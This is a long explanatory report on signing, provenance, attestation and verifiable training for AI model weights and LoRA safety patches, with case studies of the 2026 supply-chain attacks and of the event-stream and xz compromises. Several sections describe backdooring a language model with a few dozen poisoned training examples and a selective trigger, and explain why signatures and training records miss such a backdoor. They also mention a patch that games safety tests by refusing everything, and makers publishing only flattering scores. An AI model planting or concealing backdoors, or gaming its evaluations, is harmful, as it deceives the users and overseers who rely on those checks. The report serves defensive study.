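On Hugging Face, makers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and 296 of those signatures were valid. The registry's rules affected how many people signed by far the most, and a dedicated tool most affected whether they signed correctly. Well-known attacks and new government standards had no visible effect on any of the four registries. So the attacks of 2026 will probably not lead many makers to sign unless hubs require it or do it for them.

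Software developers sign more of their code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion code changes, although code-hosting sites add many of these automatically. Sigstore and similar certificates accounted for only 0.02% of the signatures.

Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (June 2026) that automated build systems can upload models without a stored password, which removes one secret that attackers could steal. By mid-November it had also added login by fingerprint or security key, and a filter that shows only one author's models. These features protect accounts and help users find the right one, but they do not give downloaders a signature to check.

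A signature is also useless if nobody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that companies still have to set up this check by hand on the servers that download and run models. Red Hat sells a product that can check signatures automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers.

Even when a developer signs a model, users often download a different file. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and confirm that it produces the same file.

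Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Only one matched when they used the information on the model's page. Seven matched on a standard PC processor after they supplied two missing details: the number format used for each block of weights and a setting that affects how the conversion program rounds. In a test on one model, the rounding setting made almost no difference to quality, but it changed the file and therefore the digest.

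Whoever makes a quantized copy can sign it, but that signature proves only who made the copy, not whether it is faithful to the developer's signed original. The company would face the same problem if it merged Medsafe Lab's adapter into its model and compressed the result. It should check the lab's signature before merging, then sign the merged files itself so that it can detect later changes.

### Should hubs sign every upload?

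Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should sign models by default. They aim to make tampering detectable, because security researchers have never managed to prevent malware or deception entirely. Makers already log in to upload a model, so the hub could confirm their identity to Sigstore and the upload tool could sign the model without any extra work from them.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype of this on Kaggle, Google's model hub. Kaggle signs each upload with the uploader's hub identity, displays the result and keeps lists of who may sign for each organisation. OpenSSF writes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account, though that depends on how carefully the hub decides who may use Meta's name.

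The paper also considers the opposing view that these risks are not the most urgent ones, that the tools are changing too quickly to settle on a solution, and that any solution would cost too much. The reply on timing is reasonable, since hubs can add signing without any change to the software that people use for training. Urgency is harder to judge. Some of the attacks that users have faced, or could face, would get past a signature check:

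| Attack | Would a signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An impostor copies a well-known model, as with Privacy Filter | Only to users who know the real maker's signing identity |
| A maker adds a malicious template to their own model, as Mir2k did | No, because the maker can sign the new version |
| A thief uses a stolen hub credential to replace a trusted patch | Yes, if the maker signs with a separate account. Probably not, if the hub signs every upload |
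| An intruder changes files on the hub's servers | Yes, if the intruder cannot also sign in the maker's name |
| Someone registers the name of a deleted account | Yes, if the signer's identity is more than the account name |

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023, and some maintainers can change hundreds of models. If the hub signed every upload automatically, a thief with one of these tokens might get a valid signature on their upload. The log would record that signature, so the maker could find it there.

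Automatic signing is easier for makers, but users have to trust the hub. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that with signing, the risk of a hub altering a model "is completely eliminated". That is true only if makers sign before they upload, using an identity the hub does not control, and users accept only models with that signature. The coalition recommends signing as early as possible, ideally right after training, because an insider could change the model before publication.

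Google (2025) also claims too much. It states that signing during training and checking before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided that nobody has compromised the training systems. But a malicious maker can train a backdoored patch on secure systems and sign it. Meiklejohn and colleagues more carefully accept that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its maker produced it. The coalition would add signed statements about training and test results, but these raise further questions.

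### Usability, privacy and cost

Problems with keys caused more than 99% of the signing failures that Schorlemmer and colleagues found on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023. Sigstore spares makers most of the work of managing keys. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites usability studies in which developers' willingness to sign depended heavily on how well the tools fitted their usual work, so signing at upload should help.

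*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five systems that tie signatures to identities, concludes that these systems shift usability problems rather than solve them. With model patches, much of the remaining difficulty seems to fall on users. The maker only has to log in, while the user has to find the right account name from a reliable source, know which provider it belongs to and type both correctly. A badge on the hub's page would spare users these steps, but they would have to trust the hub again.

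Sigstore's public log also raises privacy problems. It stores the signer's certificate, which often includes an email address, but not the model itself. Because nobody can delete entries, the address stays public. An entry can also reveal that an organisation is preparing a release. A maker can avoid using a personal address by signing from an automated build system, which is identified by the address of a build script. An organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't watch the log for suspicious entries.

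The cost of computing digests matters mainly for very large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues' program splits large files into chunks, by default 1 GB each, so that it can process several at once:

digest = H(H(C₁), H(C₂), …, H(Cₙ))

They timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to compute digests | Total time to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
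| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 seconds | 1.48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |

Signing time rises steeply once a model no longer fits in the server's memory, because the program then has to wait for the disk. Checking takes about as long as signing, since the user has to compute the same digests. With the largest models, this makes it a burden to follow the coalition's advice to check again each time a model loads. A 40 MB patch is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest model in the table, so an ordinary laptop should compute its digest in well under a second.

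## Can anyone prove how a patch was made or tested?

A patch maker can partly prove how a patch was made or tested. If the maker publishes the training data, program and settings, someone else can repeat the training of a small patch in well under an hour and check that it produces the same file. When the data has to stay private, secure hardware can produce a signed statement of how the patch was trained or what it scored on a test. But researchers have extracted the keys used to sign such statements with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Neither method shows that the training data was harmless or that the test was good. Few patch makers are likely to use these methods yet, since hardly any even sign their files.

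### A signed record of every step

Medsafe Lab's signature covers the finished patch but not how the lab made it. For that the lab needs attestations, which are signed statements about a file. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed a system that links the attestations for successive steps of making software. Suppose the lab uses it for a patch that takes three steps:

1. A researcher collects questions about medicines, writes safe answers and saves them as a data file.
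2. A training service trains the adapter on that file.
3. An outside tester runs the patched assistant on a set of test questions.

The lab first signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, the files that pass between them and the keys that may sign for each step. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the digests of the files that went in and came out. The company's checking program then confirms that the right party signed each record and that each step started from exactly the files the previous step produced. If someone adds examples to the data file before training, its digest changes and the check fails.

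A layout can also require several parties to carry out the same step and get the same result. Separate keys limit the damage from theft, because a thief with the tester's key can forge a test result but not a training record. The key that signs the layout is more sensitive, because anyone who steals it can rewrite the rules.

Torres-Arias and colleagues report that the cloud company Datadog and the Linux distribution Debian use in-toto. They conclude that the deployments they studied could have dealt with 83% to 100% of past attacks on software supply chains.

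In words, the record of the training step might be:

> This service ran the training program with digest 04de… on the base model with digest 7f20… and the data file with digest a61c…. It used rank 8, 300 steps of 32 examples and random seed 42. The result was adapter_model.safetensors, with digest 9b41….

The record should include the base model's digest because the lab's signed manifest covers only the patch's own files. It should also include the seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from, because a malicious maker could tamper with those numbers.

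### Who writes the record

Medsafe Lab could write this record itself and put in any digests it liked. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard from the OpenSSF, grades build records by how hard they are to fake. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | What the user gets | Who signs | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the maker built the file | Possibly nobody | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
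| 2 | A record from a hosted build service | The service | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | A record from a service that isolates each build and keeps its signing key out of the build's reach | The service | Most tampering during the build, including by other customers or with stolen passwords |

A dishonest lab can forge a level 1 record by writing it by hand. From level 2 upwards, the lab would have to trick the service, though at level 2 its own code may be able to do that. At level 3, the user relies on the service more than on the maker. Attackers can also exploit an honest maker's release process. In May 2026, they got their code into the release process of the TanStack software project, and according to SLSA, the records for the malicious packages listed the correct project and builder.

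A user who doesn't want to examine every attestation can look for an SLSA verification summary. To produce it, one trusted verifier checks all the attestations and signs a single result.

### Repeating the training

The company may not want to rely on a training service either. It could repeat the training with the ingredients listed in the record and compare digests. But the same training normally gives slightly different numbers on different types of GPU, and a single different bit changes the digest.

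The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences grow over many training steps.

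Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences between three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of them. The rest come from values close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU computes 0.12501 and another 0.12499, rounding to two decimals gives 0.13 and 0.12. So the trainer logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds the same way.

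With GPT-2, a small language model, the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log took up about 20 MB per step, or 6 GB for 300 steps. A dishonest trainer could choose some of the rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer too few options to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

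If the two results differ, the lab and the company can find the step where their runs diverged. Both save a digest of the weights after every step. They compare the digests from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. For 300 steps, nine comparisons are enough. A judge then has to repeat only that step to see who is right.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach from the company Gensyn. Gensyn's software performs every operation in a fixed order on all hardware, so it needs no rounding log. The company used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights and released the model, all its pretraining data and an audit tool. The tool can repeat any training step, bit for bit, on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

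Open-1B shows that a maker can publish a language model whose training outsiders can check exactly. The main drawback was that training ran about five times slower than with standard software. Donaghy and colleagues also say the library that fixes the order of operations is proprietary, which may make the library itself harder to audit.

### Why a small patch is cheap to check

Repeating all of Open-1B's training on one machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn asks many volunteers to check a few steps each. The original run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days:

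48 × 27.8 × 24 ≈ 32,000 GPU-hours

A patch needs far less. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, trained LoRA adapters for a Llama model with eight billion weights. Each step took 3.80 seconds with settings that make training exactly repeatable on matching hardware. The 300 steps in Medsafe Lab's record would therefore take

300 × 3.80 seconds = 1,140 seconds = 19 minutes, or about 0.3 GPU-hours

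That is about 100,000 times less than for Open-1B, although the base model is five times larger. Even if Open-1B had trained at normal speed, the ratio would be about 20,000. The two projects used different GPUs, so these figures are rough.

Three hundred steps of 32 examples each would cover Mou and colleagues' 4,000 jailbreak examples more than twice. Longer examples would take more time, as would a method like TRACE, which repeatedly damages and repairs the model.

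Almost all of the saving comes from the shorter training run, because each step still has to pass its examples through the whole base model. A patch also reduces the space needed to store the training state, which an auditor needs to start partway through the run. The usual training method keeps two running averages for every number it trains, so the state for the company's 20 million numbers contains 60 million, or 240 MB at 32 bits each. The state for training all the weights of an eight-billion-weight model would take 96 GB.

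An auditor with many patches to check could repeat only some of the steps. In the system of Xia and colleagues, the trainer first commits to the digests of all its records and only then learns which steps the auditor will check. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 23% if five steps are false and 5% if only one is. The auditor also has to repeat the steps between the last saved state and the chosen one, which raised the 23% to 55% in one of the calculations.

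This is weak protection against a backdoor. Lelle's backdoor needed only about 20 poisoned examples, which would fit into a single training step of 32 examples, though one step might not be enough for the model to learn it. Xia and colleagues tried focusing the checks on steps where the reported numbers looked unusual. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had changed the learning rate, but raised it by 38% when the trainer had skipped some updates. For a single patch that takes 19 minutes to train, it is simpler to repeat the whole run.

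In tests, 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals exactly. But the auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer, and the method slowed training of a seven-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%.

### Checks that accept a near match

An older method, proof-of-learning, does not require exact matches. The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals during training. A verifier repeats the stretches of training where the weights changed most and accepts the resulting weights if they are close enough to the saved ones.

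Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged such proofs. One weakness, Xia and colleagues explain, is that an attacker can make many small changes that each stay within the tolerance. The method also needs a lot of storage. Saving GPT-2's state would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log.

Other researchers have tried to prove which data a model was trained on. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a 2023 method resists several known forgeries, but it assumes that models temporarily fit their training data too closely, which may not always be true. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods give only probable answers and could miss a few undisclosed examples, which are enough to create a backdoor.

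### Proofs that keep the data secret

Medsafe Lab may have trained its patch on real patients' questions, which it cannot publish. A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab show that it followed the record without revealing the questions. The lab's computer writes the training as a long list of equations and produces a proof that data with the stated digest satisfies them all. The company can then check the proof.

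*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that covers almost exactly what the lab's sample record contains. It links the digest of the base model, the training program and its settings, a commitment to the data, and the digest of the result. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA training.

Making the proof can take a long time. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for an image model with 10 million weights. Their own method trained and audited a step of the same task in six seconds. At 22 minutes per step, 300 steps would take more than four and a half days, and the company's model is about 700 times larger than the image model. Other designs may be much faster. *VeriLoRA* reports that one design proved a single epoch, normally one pass through the training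 data, in under a minute for networks with tens of millions of weights.

A patch's small size helps less with proofs of training than with retraining. The proof has to cover updates to only 20 million numbers, but it must also cover running every example through the base model. Storage can also be a problem. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that sends its certificate straight to the verifier during training because the certificate is so large.

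### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, out of reach of the computer's owner. As the program loads, the processor computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. If the program trains a patch and records digests of its inputs and the finished patch, the company can check the signature and learn which inputs produced the patch, while the data stays private and nobody has to repeat the training.

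Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of this for language models in *PAL*M*, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It added less than 11% to the time for common operations. They aimed for low overhead relative to secure hardware alone, so this figure probably excludes the time that the secure hardware itself adds.

Their system can also attest how a quantized copy was made, which would help with the GGUF files that Liu and Tsai struggled to reproduce. The attestation would link the quantized copy to the developer's original, so outsiders would not have to repeat the conversion.

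*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise for makers without secure GPUs. Training runs at full speed on ordinary hardware, and a secure processor later repeats a sample of it.

The protection varies with the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

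### How researchers stole the keys

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the secure hardware in recent Intel and AMD servers. They placed a home-made circuit board between the server and one of its memory modules to observe the encrypted data passing between them. On these chips, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. They used the repeated patterns to recover a key used to authenticate the attestations of an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

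With this key they could sign a false report about any program. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU work without protection. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for such a set-up in earlier work.

Intel told the researchers that no update could fix the memory encryption in its current chips. Both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which also covers a related attack called Battering RAM, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

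These attacks matter for patches because the maker may own the machine. If Medsafe Lab trained the patch on its own server, it could extract the key and sign the sample record with any data digest it liked. Its attestation would then be hardly more reliable than the lab's own claim. An attestation from a guarded cloud data centre is stronger, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the user then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding checks on a machine's location.

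Some attacks don't need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, cites a 2026 paper in which researchers used only software to extract the secret behind one server chip's signing keys.

### Honest records of poisoned data

These methods can all help confirm that Medsafe Lab trained on the file with digest a61c…, but they can't show that the file is harmless. If 25 of its 4,000 examples teach a backdoor, anyone who repeats the training will get the same backdoored patch, and the digests will match. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave this attack out of scope.

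Users can look for poisoned examples in a small patch's training data by reading all of it. At 20 seconds each, 4,000 examples take about 22 hours. Nobody could read the 400 billion tokens that Gensyn used for Open-1B. An attentive reader would have had a fair chance of noticing Lelle's poisoned examples, which were hijacking attempts labelled as harmless, but an attacker could write subtler ones.

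Patch makers may have good reasons not to publish their safety data, which can contain working jailbreaks and private information. A maker could instead let an outside reviewer read the data and sign a statement about it, as an extra step in the maker's in-toto layout. Users would then depend on how carefully the reviewer read the data.

A record of a model's training data is still useful if that data turns out to be poisoned. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) sets out a plan at OpenSSF to combine model signatures, model cards and SLSA records, so that users could look up which models a maker had trained on the poisoned data set.

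### Attested test scores

Makers normally type their own test scores into the model card, and nothing prevents them from inventing the numbers. An attested score comes with a signed statement that others can check, showing which model, test program and questions produced it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's secure hardware to produce model cards with attested scores for accuracy, fairness and resistance to misleading inputs. A separate certifier can vouch for the test data, which makes it harder for the maker to substitute an easier set.

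Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the idea to language models and to parties who don't trust each other:

1. A secure computer starts a publicly known program and proves to both sides that it is running it.
2. The model's provider sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The secure computer runs the test, signs a statement that ties the score to the digests of the model, program and questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.

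Neither side sees the other's files. An open patch has no secret weights to protect, so its users would benefit mainly from keeping the questions secret, because a maker who has never seen them cannot train the patch to answer them.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on a Llama model with eight billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Secure processor | Same number of processor cores, no protection | Ordinary GPU |
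|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the study's prices, the secure processor cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

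The MMLU scores show why the digest matters. The processors ran a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which scored about seven points lower than the 16-bit version on the GPU. Other settings also differed and may explain part of the gap.

For Medsafe Lab's patch, the statement would need to include the digests of the base model and the adapter, along with the chat template and any compression. The company would then have to confirm that its own server uses the same combination.

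Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify test scores. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the maker commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, then returns a score with a proof that those weights produced it. This order prevents the maker from adjusting the model to the questions. The method is most useful when the weights are secret, since an auditor can download an open patch and run the test directly.

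An attested score can be accurate but misleading. For example, a patch that refuses everything gets a perfect score on dangerous requests. A maker could also run 20 good tests and publish only the most flattering result. The lab's layout could prevent this by listing the tests before training begins, because the company's check would then fail if any result were missing.

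## What do attacks on software registries show about these checks?

A software package can have a valid signature and a truthful build record and still contain malware. In May and August 2026, attackers published malicious packages through the projects' own release systems, with genuine provenance. In two older cases, event-stream and xz, the attacker had become a maintainer with the right to publish. Comparing each release with the previous version would have exposed most of these attacks. This comparison doesn't work for a safety patch's weights, because nobody can read them, but it can work for its training data.

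### How an outsider used TanStack's release system

TanStack is a collection of free libraries for building websites, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Installing one started a program that collected keys and login tokens for cloud services and code sites. The program also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to SLSA, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

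TanStack used trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts releases from a particular build script rather than from anyone with a password. The attacker therefore did not need an npm password. When the script runs on GitHub's machines, GitHub issues a short-lived token that names the repository and the script. npm accepts the package if these names match the project's settings. The script can also log in to Sigstore with the same kind of token, so a single run can publish a package and sign its provenance.

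TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote a postmortem the same day. traeai's *Postmortem*, which reproduces it, gives the sequence:

1. The attacker copied a TanStack repository and proposed a change from the copy. One of the project's scripts automatically built each proposal to measure its size, so it ran the attacker's code before any maintainer had looked at it.
2. That code altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that the project's scripts share to save time. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, 42 minutes after opening it.
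3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. This started the release script, which loaded the altered files from the cache.
4. The malware took the publishing token from the build machine's memory and sent its own packages to npm.

The script's tests failed, so it skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware had already published a malicious version of each package. A second run loaded the same cache and published another malicious version of each.

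*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five earlier compromises to GitHub settings of this kind, which tied for the most common root cause in the survey.

### True statements about a compromised build

The main statements in the malicious packages' provenance were true: GitHub's hosted machines had built the packages, the source was TanStack's repository, and the project's release script had run. According to the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker had not modified the script. A user who checked for the expected builder, repository and script would have found all three and might have concluded that the script had produced the packages, but malware running alongside the script had produced them.

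Some reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance, the highest SLSA grade. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 service would have stopped one run from altering another's cache. That is a fair defence for this attack, but that protection would not have helped against the August attack, which didn't use a cache.

Two other checks would have flagged the malicious packages. The first is checking whether the release run succeeded. Both runs ended in failure, but the packages appeared on npm while the runs were still in progress. SLSA notes that standard checking tools don't look at whether a run succeeded. The second is rebuilding the packages from the public source on a separate machine, which would have revealed a difference because the malicious versions contained an extra file of about 2.3 MB.

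Outsiders noticed the attack before TanStack, which had no alerts of its own. The postmortem's summary gives the detection time as within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first report at about 19:50, 29 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second. It also credits two different researchers with the discovery. TanStack could not withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. Linsley wrote that waiting for npm to remove them added hours.

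InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack acknowledged the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not broken the tests. Even half an hour was enough for the attack to reach well-defended companies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from OpenAI's code repositories through two employees. The software company Grafana Labs was another victim, although its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

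A patch maker could face the same attack. Suppose Medsafe Lab uses Hugging Face's version of trusted publishing. An outsider proposes a small correction to the lab's test program, and the lab's system automatically runs the proposed code, which adds 25 poisoned examples to a cached copy of the training data. The next patch trained on that copy will have a backdoor and the lab's genuine signature.

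An in-toto layout would catch this, and so would repeating the training from the published data.

### A safety tool that delivered malware

guardrails-ai is a Python package that checks the output of language models for unsafe or badly formed answers. On the same day as the TanStack attack, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on the Python registry PyPI. The maintainers confirm this in their advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). Security researchers found the malware within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package.

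Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises a fuller account from the project. The attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start build scripts in several of the company's repositories. This exposed the secrets the project used for publishing. The malicious version had about 15 extra lines in one file. When a program on a Linux computer loaded the package, those lines downloaded and ran a second program.

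The attack seems to be part of the same wave as the attack on TanStack. The second program came from a web domain that imitated TanStack's name, and Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) lists the same domain among the signs of infection. The Hacker News reports that researchers linked both attacks to a group called TeamPCP.

Nobody has published a count of victims. The maintainers saw no requests to their own servers from the malicious version, but this is weak evidence that few people ran it, because the malware contacted the attacker's server. The project later released a clean version, 0.10.2, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-45758*.

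The attacker passed PyPI's login check by using the real publishing secrets. Comparing the new version with 0.10.0 would have exposed the extra lines. Requiring provenance might also have stopped the release, since an upload made with a stolen secret normally has no signed build record. But that works only if users expect such a record, and they won't if earlier versions had none.

Security tools attract attackers because people install them willingly and often run them alongside valuable passwords. Two months earlier, attackers had compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. PyPI (2026) reports that the attack exposed a publishing token, and that malicious releases of two packages, litellm and telnyx, followed. Developers use litellm to connect their programs to many language models.

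A safety patch has a similar appeal. The company with the unsafe assistant is under pressure to fix the assistant's answers about medicines, so it may be less critical of a file described as a fix. If a thief used Medsafe Lab's hub password to replace the patch, the company would notice only if it expected a signature from the lab's separate signing account.

### What trusted publishing protects

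Trusted publishing is a good defence against stolen publishing passwords, because there is no lasting password to steal. It also makes an upload from outside the release system easier to recognise. Two attacks from May 2026 show the difference:

- The malicious version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package had no matching source version or release run, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026).
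- The security company StepSecurity found the same mismatch in Microsoft's durabletask package. An attacker with the real publishing credentials had uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes.

In both cases, a user who required a build record from the project's own repository would have rejected the files. PyPI recommended trusted publishing to the maintainers of litellm and telnyx, and both projects adopted it.

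Trusted publishing identifies the script, so any code that gets into the script's run can publish under its identity, as TanStack's experience shows. Linsley complained that nobody has to review each release. Separating building from publishing is a better answer than going back to passwords, which would bring back the old problem.

Since May 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, has let maintainers hold each npm release until someone approves it with a second login factor, such as a security key. If they use this optional step, malware in a build run can submit a package but not release it. In June, GitHub also stopped less trusted runs from altering shared caches, which closes the route attackers used against TanStack. TanStack turned off its caches and removed the risky setting, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

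An approval step would suit patch makers well. A small group might release a patch a few times a year, so having a person confirm each release would take little time. That person could check that the upload's digest matches that of the adapter the group tested. The step would add much less protection if they approved uploads without checking.

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a small storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. The attack used a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), it compromised 444 packages and produced 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours.

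The attack had two stages, and provenance would have helped in only one of them.

In the first, the attackers added malware to the source code of Wray's projects and created new releases. The projects' own scripts then built and published 11 packages. The provenance of keyv 6.0.0 correctly identified the exact source version, which was the attackers'. Rebuilding the package from that source would have reproduced the malware. No level of SLSA build provenance would have flagged the malware, because nothing went wrong in the build.

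In the second stage, the worm stole credentials from computers that had installed an infected package and used them to republish 433 more packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* found that the worm could use only npm tokens that allowed publishing without a second login factor. Requiring a second factor for every release would therefore have stopped this part of the spread. Packages published with stolen tokens would probably also have lacked provenance, as happened with axios, another popular package that attackers compromised in March 2026.

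In the first stage, the attackers disguised the malicious change as a routine release that updated version numbers in many files. They also added a test that treated the malware as an intended feature, then deleted the test about 20 minutes later. But the published package was easy to recognise as suspicious. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) compared keyv 6.0.0 with the trial version that preceded it. The library's working code was identical, and only three files differed: two new ones containing the malware, and the package's settings file, which now made npm run the malware during installation.

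According to Likhith, the malicious source changes made in Wray's name were unsigned, so a rule requiring a signature from a key kept outside GitHub would have blocked them. But Snyk found that another malicious change had GitHub's "verified" badge. GitHub had signed it on behalf of an automated account, and the badge did not show that Wray had approved it.

Snyk dates the first public reports to 14 minutes after the release of keyv 6.0.0, but removal took longer. An hour and 41 minutes after the release, npm still installed the compromised versions of eight of the 11 packages by default.

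In the patch version of this attack, someone takes over Medsafe Lab's GitHub account, adds 25 poisoned examples to the official data file and starts a normal release. Neither the training record nor a repeat of the training would reveal the poison. A rule requiring a second person to approve changes to the data would help. SLSA's separate levels for source code record whether such a review took place, and a lab could apply the same idea to its training data.

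The company could also compare the new data file with the previous one. If a release adds only 100 examples, reading them at 20 seconds each takes about half an hour.

### When the attacker is the maintainer

Two older attacks began with people instead of passwords or build systems.

By 2018 Dominic Tarr no longer used his JavaScript package event-stream, which had about two million downloads a week. A volunteer known as right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the publishing rights. In September right9ctrl made event-stream load another package, flatmap-stream. A version of flatmap-stream released in October contained malware.

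The attacker had encrypted the malware using the description of a Bitcoin wallet app called Copay as the key, so it could decrypt itself only when Copay's developers built their app. Inside the app, it tried to steal customers' Bitcoin. The package worked normally for everyone else. The malware went unnoticed for more than six weeks, until a developer investigated a warning about an outdated function.

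npm's check on who could publish passed, since right9ctrl had permission. A signature from the new maintainer would have been valid too. Two other checks would have raised questions. Users who had recorded Tarr's signing key, if he had used one, would have noticed a new signer. And the malicious code was in the flatmap-stream package on npm but not in its public source.

Safety patches are vulnerable to this kind of handover because small groups make many of them. For example, the student who maintains Medsafe Lab's patch might graduate, and a stranger might offer to keep it up to date for new versions of the base model. A backdoor could be as selective as the event-stream malware. If its trigger were a sentence from one company's standing instructions to its assistant, everyone else who tested the patch would find nothing wrong.

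The attack on xz, a compression program included in most Linux systems, took more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share the job. Jia Tan gradually earned the right to publish releases, and in February and March 2024 published two versions with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login.

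Only someone with the attacker's private key could use the xz backdoor, so outsiders could not have found it by sending test messages to a server. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor for classifiers relies on the same principle. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor at the end of March, about five weeks after the first malicious release. He had noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not most of the stable ones.

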